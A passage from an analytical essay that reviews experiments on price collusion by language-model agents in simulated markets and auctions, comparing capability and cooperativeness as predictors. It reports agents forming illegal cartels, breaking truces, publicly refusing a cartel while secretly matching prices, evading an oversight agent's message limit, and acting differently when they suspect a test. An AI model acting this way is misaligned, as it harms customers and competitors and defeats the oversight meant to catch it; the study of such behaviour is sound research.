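with skill and cooperativeness both measured in standard deviations. The family term absorbs whatever the models of one provider have in common. If the strong hypothesis is right, c should be close to zero. To test the weak hypothesis, the researchers could leave out one family at a time and see whether skill or cooperativeness better predicts how much its models collude.

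Each model should face copies of itself and also a fixed panel of other sellers, since Lee's results show how much the other sellers matter. Pairing large models with small ones, as Keppo and colleagues did, tests the effect of a gap in ability between rivals rather than the effect of the ability they share. In every market, the researchers should also force one firm to cut its price and record how the others respond. Otherwise they could not distinguish a capable model that sustains a high price by threatening retaliation from a weaker one that opened at 2.50 and stopped adjusting.

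## Markets in which the agents can talk

Sellers that can only post prices have to guess where their rivals will settle. In Lee's markets, Claude's agents guessed successfully, while DeepSeek's often drifted into a price war. If sellers can send messages, coordinating takes much less skill, because one of them can name a price and ask the others to match it.

Sellers are still tempted to cheat after they make an agreement, so each has to judge whether the others will keep it. Among the students Boczoń and colleagues studied, chat greatly increased cooperation, but the increase was much smaller when games were likely to end soon.

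### Willingness to break a rule

Explicit collusion is illegal, and language models learn about cartel cases from their training text, so whether a model joins a cartel depends partly on its willingness to break a rule it knows. This disposition is different from kindness, since a seller that is ruthless toward its rivals can still refuse to fix prices because doing so is illegal, while one that cares about its rivals' profits can see nothing wrong with an agreement that protects them. The prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game and public goods games don't measure this disposition, because none of them contains a rule that a player might want to break.

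Some agents may refuse to break the law whatever the odds of being caught, while others may only weigh the likely penalty against the profit. In the two-firm test market with a δ of 0.95, colluding forever at the monopoly price is worth about 2.29 more than competing forever. If the penalty is 20 periods of competitive profit, or 4.46, an agent that weighs the two will collude unless it thinks it has more than a 51 percent chance of paying the penalty. Both kinds of agent will refuse to collude in a test where getting caught seems likely, so such a test can't distinguish them.

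### Thirteen models in an auction

A 2025 benchmark tested 13 language models in auctions with an optional message channel. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all language models, and lasted eight rounds. Traders submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. Each agent had instructions to maximize its cumulative profit, with no suggestion to coordinate. OpenAI's o3 then read the records and scored the agents' conduct for illegality on a scale up to 10. The table shows the share of games in which each model scored 7 or more.

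| Developer | Reasoning models | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini: 30% | Grok 3: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71% | V3: 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51% | GPT-4o: 23% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39% | |
| Anthropic | | Claude Opus 4: 36%; Claude Sonnet 4: 32% |
| Mistral | | Mistral Medium 3: 47% |

Qwen-3 235B, which can run with or without reasoning, scored 57 percent. The reasoning models in the table average 55 percent and the others 31 percent. Reasoning models also scored higher within each of the three developers that have both kinds, so differences between developers are less likely to explain the gap. The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because R1 and V3 share a base model and differ mainly in their later training.

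The exceptions make it hard to attribute the pattern to skill in general. o3 is a larger model than o4-mini but scored lower. Grok 3 Mini scored below Mistral Medium 3 and both Claude models, which did not use reasoning, despite running with high reasoning itself. GPT-4o had one of the lowest rates, yet in one game it arranged for two sellers to take turns winning. A model therefore doesn't need advanced reasoning to organize a cartel.

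The scores also depend on a single judge, o3, which was one of the models under test. It sometimes gave high scores to deals between a seller and a buyer. In a version where sellers could not message one another, o3 gave a 10 to a DeepSeek R1 agent that had asked a buyer to bid 50 against its own ask of 14, for a price of 32. Agreeing on a price with a customer is usually just bargaining, although this deal may have shut out other sellers.

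Even a perfect judge would have measured illegal conduct rather than its effect on prices. Reasoning models may simply write more explicit proposals. The instructions also described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system, so an agent could have concluded that it was not responsible for obeying the law.

### Messages, threats and supervision

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) measured prices as well as conversation. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each could trade one lot per round, and a lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In most conditions, sellers could message one another once per round.

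The researchers also tested two kinds of pressure. In the oversight condition, the instructions warned sellers that they would lose their license if they colluded, and another agent read their messages. If that agent found clear collusion, it limited all sellers to five characters per message. In the urgency condition, the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission any seller that did not keep healthy margins. GPT-4.1 ran all the sellers in the next table. The number of trades is an estimate, equal to total profit divided by the average profit per trade.

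| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher prices and their asks became more similar. The average trade price rose by $2.81, an increase just short of statistical significance by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. Talking made it easy for sellers to agree on a price, but they seem to have earned less because they held out for prices that buyers often refused.

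Any price between $80 and $100 is competitive in this market, because five sellers want to sell and five buyers want to buy. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' and buyers' valuations. At $96, the sellers gain more from each trade than the buyers do, but they could have achieved that without colluding.

Oversight lowered the price by about $4, although some sellers tried to get around the message limit with single characters such as a downward arrow. Urgency raised the price by almost $6, and adding oversight to urgency made almost no difference. The same model ran every seller, so a test of its skill could not have predicted the $10 range in prices. However, the urgency note also said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades, which gives a seller a reason to hold out for a high price even without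 colluding.

In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and traded at a higher average price ($91.44, compared with $88.63). Claude's sellers were more willing to lower their asks to make a sale. This could reflect a more accommodating disposition or better judgment about what buyers would accept, but two models are too few to tell which.

### Anthropic's pricing game

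Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

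Anthropic counts the silent price matching as collusion too. Whether matching indicates collusion depends on how far the price was above cost, because identical sellers in a competitive market would also charge the same price.

Anthropic attributes the collusion largely to conformity, the tendency of copies of a model to make the same choice in the same situation. Conformity can also work against cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Two markets with equally skilled agents could therefore have very different prices, depending on which choice the model tends to make.

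The same work concludes that prosocial behavior and other capabilities are largely independent. Its evidence is a software task in which three copies of a model had incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program. More capable models often locked out the other copies before reaching a truce. But Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These results make capability and prosocial behavior look more positively related than independent, at least in this task.

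### A year in the vending business

In longer simulations, agents do more than set prices. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, manages stock and deals with customers. According to a slide reproduced in AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks listed. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

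The Arena's instructions affect how to interpret collusion there. Anthropic reports that in tests of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, agents had to maximize their profits relative to their rivals' and were told that only the most profitable would survive. A purely relative goal sets θ to −1 in the formula for sellers who care about a rival's profit. In the two-firm test market, this gives a price of 1.25, well below the competitive price of 1.47. Two sellers with such goals cannot both gain from an agreement. With three or more sellers, some can gain at the expense of the rest, or one can persuade the others to hold a price and then undercut it.

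Reece (2026) quotes an account of a July 2026 run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sold drinks alongside Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. All three agents were buying the drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Broken agreements were common in these runs. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An agent that cared about its rivals would have been more likely to keep its word, so an agent's readiness to propose a cartel was not a sign of goodwill toward the other members.

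### Successive models in the same test

Andon Labs has run these simulations on many models, which makes it possible to compare business performance with price-fixing.

| Model | Business performance | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 average balance, a record in February 2026 | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Best solo results as of early June 2026 | More frequent than with Opus 4.8 |
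| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much worse than earlier Opus models; lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs; accepted invitations in the Arena |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 alone; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs; the only model to initiate them in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in one Arena test and Fable 5 in another | Never accepted an invitation |
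| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 average balance, the best result in July 2026 | Proposed or joined agreements, then broke many truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | First in the Arena, just ahead of Opus 5 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |

The results for Opus 4.6 come from Inc. and Claude World, and the July balances come from TechFeed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the business results for Opus 4.8 and compares its price-fixing with that of Opus 4.7. The cartel counts, the Arena invitations and most of the other results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs did the 12 runs per model in other business simulations.

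The first few Claude models fit the capability hypothesis. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a report released with the model, Anthropic describes a notable shift from Sonnet 4.5, which was far less aggressive, to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which both fixed prices. The early Mythos Preview went further by turning a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatening to cut off its supplies to dictate its prices. Opus 4.8 was worse at business and less inclined to fix prices.

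Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 do not fit this pattern. Fable 5 formed more cartels than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena. GPT-5.5 finished ahead of both Claude models in separate tests without joining any cartels. Fable 5 had the best score on another Andon Labs benchmark, however, so it may have been more capable than Opus 4.8 in general. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those emails that involved coordination was more than twice as high.

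The evidence for these differences is not very strong. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap as large as 9 to 4 in about one experiment in ten. The Arena comparison is based on five runs, and the rivals changed from one test to the next.

Business performance is also a poor measure of skill here because disposition affects it. Anthropic notes that aggressiveness may be necessary to do well on Vending-Bench. An agent that refuses to lie to suppliers will tend to earn less than an equally skilled agent that lies, so some of the apparent link between performance and price-fixing could arise because a lack of scruples increases both.

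### Whether talking strengthens the link with capability

The auction benchmark suggests a stronger link between capability and collusion than the silent markets did, while the business simulations suggest a weaker one. The simulations are more informative about competent agents because they record what agents did over a long period as well as what they proposed. They also show that weak business skills don't prevent collusion once agents can talk. Opus 4.8 overpriced its drinks and fell for scams, yet it agreed with two rivals to raise prices by about a third and threatened a price war against an agent that deviated. A few emails gave it reasoning that a silent agent would have to work out from market data.

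Communication probably weakens the link between strategic capability and collusion among models that can already run a business. The remaining differences in how much they collude depend more on whether a model will propose or accept an illegal agreement. This is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, but not decisive evidence, because no study has measured strategic capability and willingness to break rules separately in the same agents.

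### Why agents refuse

Models sometimes consider or propose collusion after recognizing that it may be illegal, so ignorance of the law does not explain why some collude and others refuse. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as market stabilization. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, and TechRepublic reports that it later proposed price floors anyway.

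The models' written reasoning suggests at least two motives for refusing to collude, though it is weak evidence of what drives their choices. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Opus 4.8 seemed more concerned about consequences. In one run it declined an agreement, calling it risky and probably against the rules. In another, it decided that a tool for reporting unfair behavior did not cover price coordination, and went ahead. Andon Labs sees this as a change of motive from the earlier Claude models. The behavior is consistent with an agent that weighs the penalties for breaking the law against the gains. Such an agent may behave well in testing but collude when nobody is watching.

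Agents that suspect they are being tested may behave differently than they would in a real market. They may collude less if they expect a hidden penalty, or more if they think no real customers will suffer. Fable 5 justified withholding a payment on the ground that customers were part of the simulation. On a different set of tasks, Anthropic reports that the early Mythos Preview could tell real use from an imitation with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for Opus 4.6 and 66 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The small gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 makes it unlikely that awareness alone made Mythos Preview more aggressive.

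The differences between models most plausibly come from a disposition formed during training. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came from the same company and presumably knew the same laws, yet their readiness to fix prices fell and then rose again within a few months. General tests of character may miss this disposition. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models days before news of the truces it broke. Experiments with explicit instructions not to collude test the disposition more directly.

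Refusing an agreement does not always mean competing, either. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a run in which Fable 5 publicly turned down an invitation to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Such an agent leaves no agreement for a regulator to find. It also faces the same problem as sellers in a silent market, where success depends more on interpreting rivals' behavior correctly.

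## Do cooperativeness scores track collusion?

Language models differ much more in how often they cooperate than in how well they do on tests of strategy. This is the best argument for disposition as a predictor of collusion, because a trait that hardly varies between models cannot explain much of the variation in their prices.

The largest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games. Ten of the games counted toward a cooperation score, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a game about sharing a limited resource. Cooperation scores ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Scores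 for strategic depth varied less, from 0.54 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. But cooperation could change quickly between models from the same developer. Google's cooperation rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

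These scores fit Lee's results for four cheap models in a silent market. Two of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, are also in Affonso's data. If Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3 stand in for the other two, the cooperation scores are 57 percent for Gemini, 40 for Claude, 31 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for GPT. Lee's Δ scores fall in the same order, except that Gemini and Claude are reversed, and Lee found no significant difference between those two.

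The match also has a plausible explanation, since collusion requires one seller to try the high price first. In Affonso's study, the frontier Claude models (Sonnet and Opus) almost always cooperated in the first round and usually continued for as long as their partner did. A seller with the same habits would start with a high price and usually keep it for as long as its rival did.

The narrow range of strategy scores is less convincing. The strategic-depth games test how many steps ahead a model reasons about other players' choices, not whether it foresees retaliation in a market with no known end. Affonso also seems to give the wrong equilibrium for one game, $15 instead of $11. Two players each ask for between $11 and $20, and if the requests add up to more than $20, only the lower one pays out. Two such requests always exceed $20, so each player should undercut the other until both ask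 for $11.

### Cooperation in a known last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds each game would last, which was ten for most of the cooperation games. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so an agent that cooperates only because it fears retaliation should stop cooperating in that round. Any cooperation in the last round must have some other cause. The table shows percentages for six of the models.

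| Model | Overall score | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
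| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated about half the time in round 9 and almost never in round 10, the last round, so their cooperation depended on having future rounds to play. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not change their behavior at the end of the game. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time when they know a round is the last. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may just not reason backward from the end.

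The 57 percent for Opus 4.6 does not mean that it was generous to 57 percent of its partners regardless of how they behaved. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a partner defected. If a share f of its partners cooperated in round 9, the same habits would produce a round-10 rate of

92.8f + 4.5(1 − f).

This equals 56.9 when f is 0.59, a plausible value given that Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72 percent of earlier rounds overall. Opus 4.6 may therefore have treated round 10 like any other round and copied its partner's last move.

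That would still rule out fear of retaliation as the reason for the model's last-round cooperation. It would not show concern for the partner, because a habit of copying or a failure to notice the last round would produce the same behavior. To check for inattention, researchers could ask the model, just before round 10, what its partner could still do in response. If the model answers correctly and cooperates anyway, it has not overlooked the end of the game.

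The evidence on individual frontier models is also limited. The models played only against scripted opponents, such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

### Reasoning and one-shot cooperation

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. They first had GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game, in which each player contributed all or nothing to a pot that the experimenters doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in 33 percent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 58 percent.

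They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in four families, running 100 trials of each game. In each table cell, the first number is for the model without reasoning and the second is for the reasoning model.

| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
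| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

Reasoning lowered every number in the table, though hardly at all for Claude in the first two games. A selfish player should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the drop there could reflect better calculation by a player that was selfish all along. The drop in the dictator game is harder to explain that way, because giving money away never benefits the giver.

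The reasoning models also punished less in some games. In one, a player could pay to punish someone who had refused to cooperate with it, and the reasoning model did so less often in all four families. Punishing a stranger in a one-shot game brings no future benefit, so it is closer to resentment than to the calculated retaliation that keeps prices high. But in two other punishment games, the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more than their counterparts.

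The result most relevant to collusion comes from a ten-round public goods game. Groups of four GPT-4o agents almost always cooperated, while o1 groups of the same size cooperated about 20 percent of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its money while GPT-4o contributed, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

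This counts against the capability hypothesis, because the incentives to cooperate were at least as strong as in the pricing market. Each player doubles its starting money if everyone contributes and keeps it if nobody does, while a lone free rider ends up with 2.5 times its starting money. The critical discount factor is therefore (2.5 − 2) / (2.5 − 1), or 0.33, compared with 0.39 for the monopoly price in the two-firm test market.

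But Li and Shirado told the agents only that "future interactions are uncertain", not that the game would repeat, so an agent could reasonably treat each round as the last. Pricing agents usually have instructions to maximize long-run profit. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agents with such instructions and a high reasoning setting kept prices above the competitive level.

Affonso's longer games also suggest that reasoning affects cooperation less when players meet repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without thinking and 39.3 percent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3. Thinking raised strategic-depth scores in all three pairs but changed cooperation little.

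### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had no incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sharing a piece cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing. The instructions told all the agents to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

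Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent as many, fewer than the weaker o3-mini, which completed 50 percent. Across eight models, the correlation between performance and a general capability rating was 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.61 to 0.78. The sample is too small to rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

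Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate willingness from competence. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the best possible output, which shows that it could do the work. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to share information, output was 15 percent of the best possible. In 39 percent of its recorded private thoughts, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such thoughts.

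However, the sharing test may measure more than willingness. In the ordinary version, o3-mini's truthful replies amounted to 95 percent of the requests it received, but its output fell from 50 to 17 percent when a program made the requests. A model willing to share should have done better with that help. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed or confused it.

A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, and spelling out the best policy (ask, share, submit) raised it by 83 percent. Neither change altered the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 6 percent. An agent like o3 might therefore look unhelpful in a test that doesn't reward helping, yet readily join a cartel that pays every member.

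### Scores and collusion in the same models

Cooperation scores can differ so much between closely related models that they can only be fairly compared with collusion results from the same model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 percent, while GPT-5.3 scored 23 percent and GPT-5.4 48 percent.

The next table uses the silent pricing results of Lee and of Lee and Park, the message-based auctions in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, and the quantity-setting markets in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Lee and Park's results are corrected for their benchmark error. *Institutional AI* grades collusion in tiers, with higher tiers for more severe collusion. The last three rows draw on the vending-machine simulations. All the cooperation scores are Affonso's. The DeepSeek models have the same names in both studies but may be different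 releases.

| Market | Model | Cooperation score | Collusion result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent pricing, four firms (Lee) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | Δ = 0.79 |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Δ = −0.15 |
| Silent pricing, two firms (Lee and Park) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | Δ = 0.79 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | Δ = 0.08 |
| Quantity setting (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Average tier 2.80 |
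| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Average tier 2.93 |
| Auction with messages | DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 71% of games scored 7 or more for illegality |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | 26% of games |
| Vending business | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | Fixed prices |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | Far less aggressive |

A rank correlation would mean little with so few models. No market experiment includes more than three of the exact models that Affonso scored. The largest overlap between any of these cooperation tests and a collusion experiment is the four models shared by the sharing task and the auctions. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or 8 percent of the time. Even a perfect match would need at least five models to be statistically significant at the usual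 5 percent level.

The two silent pricing comparisons favor disposition as the predictor, since the more cooperative model had the higher Δ in both. But GPT-5 Nano's low Δ came mostly from overcharging, so a tester worried about customers would have reversed the ranking of GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also larger and generally more capable than Haiku 4.5, so either predictor could explain their difference in Δ.

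In the other comparisons, cooperativeness scores track collusion less well. GPT-5 Mini cooperated less than a quarter as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash but colluded about as much in the quantity-setting market. The two DeepSeek models had similar cooperation scores, yet R1 was nearly three times as likely to receive a high illegality score. The three Claude models in the vending business had cooperation scores within three points of one another but behaved very differently. Sonnet 4.5 was the least aggressive of them but defected most in the last round of Affonso's games, so cooperating in the last round did not indicate restraint toward customers.

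One-shot cooperation scores predict collusion even less well in the auctions. In Li and Shirado's tests, R1 cooperated less than V3, and o1 cooperated much less than GPT-4o. In the auctions, R1 had a far higher illegality rate than V3, and the later OpenAI reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had higher rates than GPT-4o. A tester who expected more cooperative models to collude more would have ranked both groups in the wrong order. The capability hypothesis fits these results better, if the judge's scores can be trusted.

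The results for the four models tested on both the sharing task and the auction also give little support to the idea that a cooperative disposition predicts collusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared the most when a program made the requests, but they had lower illegality rates in the auction than o3 and R1. Skill at the sharing task does not explain the auction results either, because R1 had the highest illegality rate but the lowest output of the four when a program answered its requests.

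### What goes into one score

A single cooperation score can combine concern for others, conditional reciprocity, fear of retaliation and compliance with the prompt. DeepSeek V3 gave away 49 percent of its money in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Unlike giving in the dictator game, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma risks losing out to a partner who defects, so a generous model may still score low if it expects others to defect.

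The score also depends on whom the model played. Claude Opus 4.6 faced scripted opponents, which cooperated in 72 percent of rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 also faced other language models, and its partners cooperated only 50 percent of the time. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1 percent of the time after a defection. With partners like those Opus had, its cooperation rate after the first round would be

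0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1, or about 51 percent,

instead of about 37. That would close almost half of the gap between the two models. The adjustment is only rough, because partners respond to how a model treats them, so some of the difference in their behavior was Haiku's own doing.

Prompts matter too. Affonso described the rules and payoffs without using a system prompt and did not test different goals at scale, so each model had to decide whether to maximize its own points, the total or something else. In a pricing market, the instructions usually tell the agent to maximize its firm's profit. A model that cooperates because it guesses the experimenter wants it to may behave quite differently once it has a clear goal, much as o3 did when Yadav and colleagues spelled out the best policy.

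The threat of retaliation contributes most to the scores of models like Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating as soon as retaliation became impossible. Its overall score of 56 percent is close to GPT-4o Mini's 50 percent, but GPT-4o Mini cooperated after 18 percent of its partners' defections and Gemini 3 Pro after only 3 percent. A rival could therefore undercut GPT-4o Mini with less risk of retaliation.

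Even a measure of reciprocity in games may not predict how a model responds to price cuts in a market. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered about 95 percent of defections with a defection. In Lee's pricing market, the same model answered 54 percent of new undercuts with a price cut in the first 30 periods, and rarely did so later. Some of those undercuts were only a cent or two, a much milder provocation than a defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

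### Is reciprocity a disposition or a skill?

Reciprocity can look like fairness, but it also serves an agent's self-interest. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while one that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. A selfish agent that can recognize a reciprocating partner should therefore cooperate for most of the game.

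GPT-5 Nano's near-zero score may therefore reflect a lack of skill as much as a lack of kindness. It defected 98 percent of the time even after a partner had cooperated, so it lost most of what it could have earned from partners who return cooperation. It seems less likely that the model was skilled enough to reason backward from round 10 and expected its partners to do the same. Their moves should have corrected that expectation, and the model also failed to find a profitable price in Lee's market, which had no known end to reason backward from.

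Reciprocity doesn't prove that a language model has strategic insight or any real concern for its partner. The model might copy its partner only because its training text is full of fair exchanges.

How a tester classifies reciprocity can determine whether disposition or capability appears to predict collusion better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reciprocates strongly and had the highest Δ in Lee and Park's comparison. This result is among the best evidence that cooperativeness predicts collusion if reciprocity counts as disposition, but it supports capability as the predictor if reciprocity counts as understanding repeated play.

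I think the most defensible way to distinguish strategic cooperation from prosocial disposition is by whether the cooperation stops when it no longer pays. By that standard, all of Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation in round 9 was strategic, since none of it continued into round 10. About half of Sonnet 4.5's was strategic, and none of Opus 4.6's was. This standard probably overstates the role of disposition, because a model that doesn't notice it is in the last round would count as kind.

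A better test would vary the discount factor in the cooperation games, as Calvano and colleagues did with their pricing programs. The change in a model's cooperation would measure how much it responds to the incentives of repeated play, and its cooperation when future payoffs count for almost nothing would be a cleaner measure of disposition. Researchers could then test separately how well each measure predicts the prices the model sets in a market.

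## Experiments that change one factor at a time

Language models differ in developer, training data and age as well as in skill and disposition, so ranking them by the prices they set doesn't show why those prices differ. An experimenter can narrow down the cause by keeping the same model and changing one thing, such as its goal or the information it receives. If prices then change by more than they vary between identical runs, the change in setup is responsible.

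Such experiments can also be precise. When Keppo and colleagues ran the same pair of pricing agents ten times, the final price had a standard deviation of less than three cents. With so little variation, ten runs per condition are enough to reliably detect a price difference of about three and a half cents.

The method has weaknesses. Adding one sentence to a prompt can change several aspects of an agent's behavior, and an effect found in one model may be absent or reversed in another.

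### How much the future counts

Keppo and colleagues used an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in the two-firm test market. In an initial competence check, with no rival and no knowledge of demand, the model settled within 1 percent of the most profitable price. In the main experiment, the prompt gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic, counting only the current period's profit). A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

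| Agents | Average final price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0 |

The two extremes match the theory of patience, but they do not show that better planners collude more. The same model, with the same ability to plan, set all of these prices. The experimenters changed the agents' goals, which in a real market the firm would choose.

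Skill does affect how an agent responds to δ. An agent that understands repeated play should keep prices high when δ is above 0.39 and have trouble doing so when it is below. An agent that merely associates "0.95" with caution might respond gradually, or not at all until δ is close to zero. Testing values of 0.3 and 0.5 would help distinguish these two kinds of agent, but the experiment used only the extremes.

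When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the vaguer instruction to prefer earlier profit, prices did not change. Unexpectedly, the agents' written plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as plans written under the same prompt without the instruction. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more.

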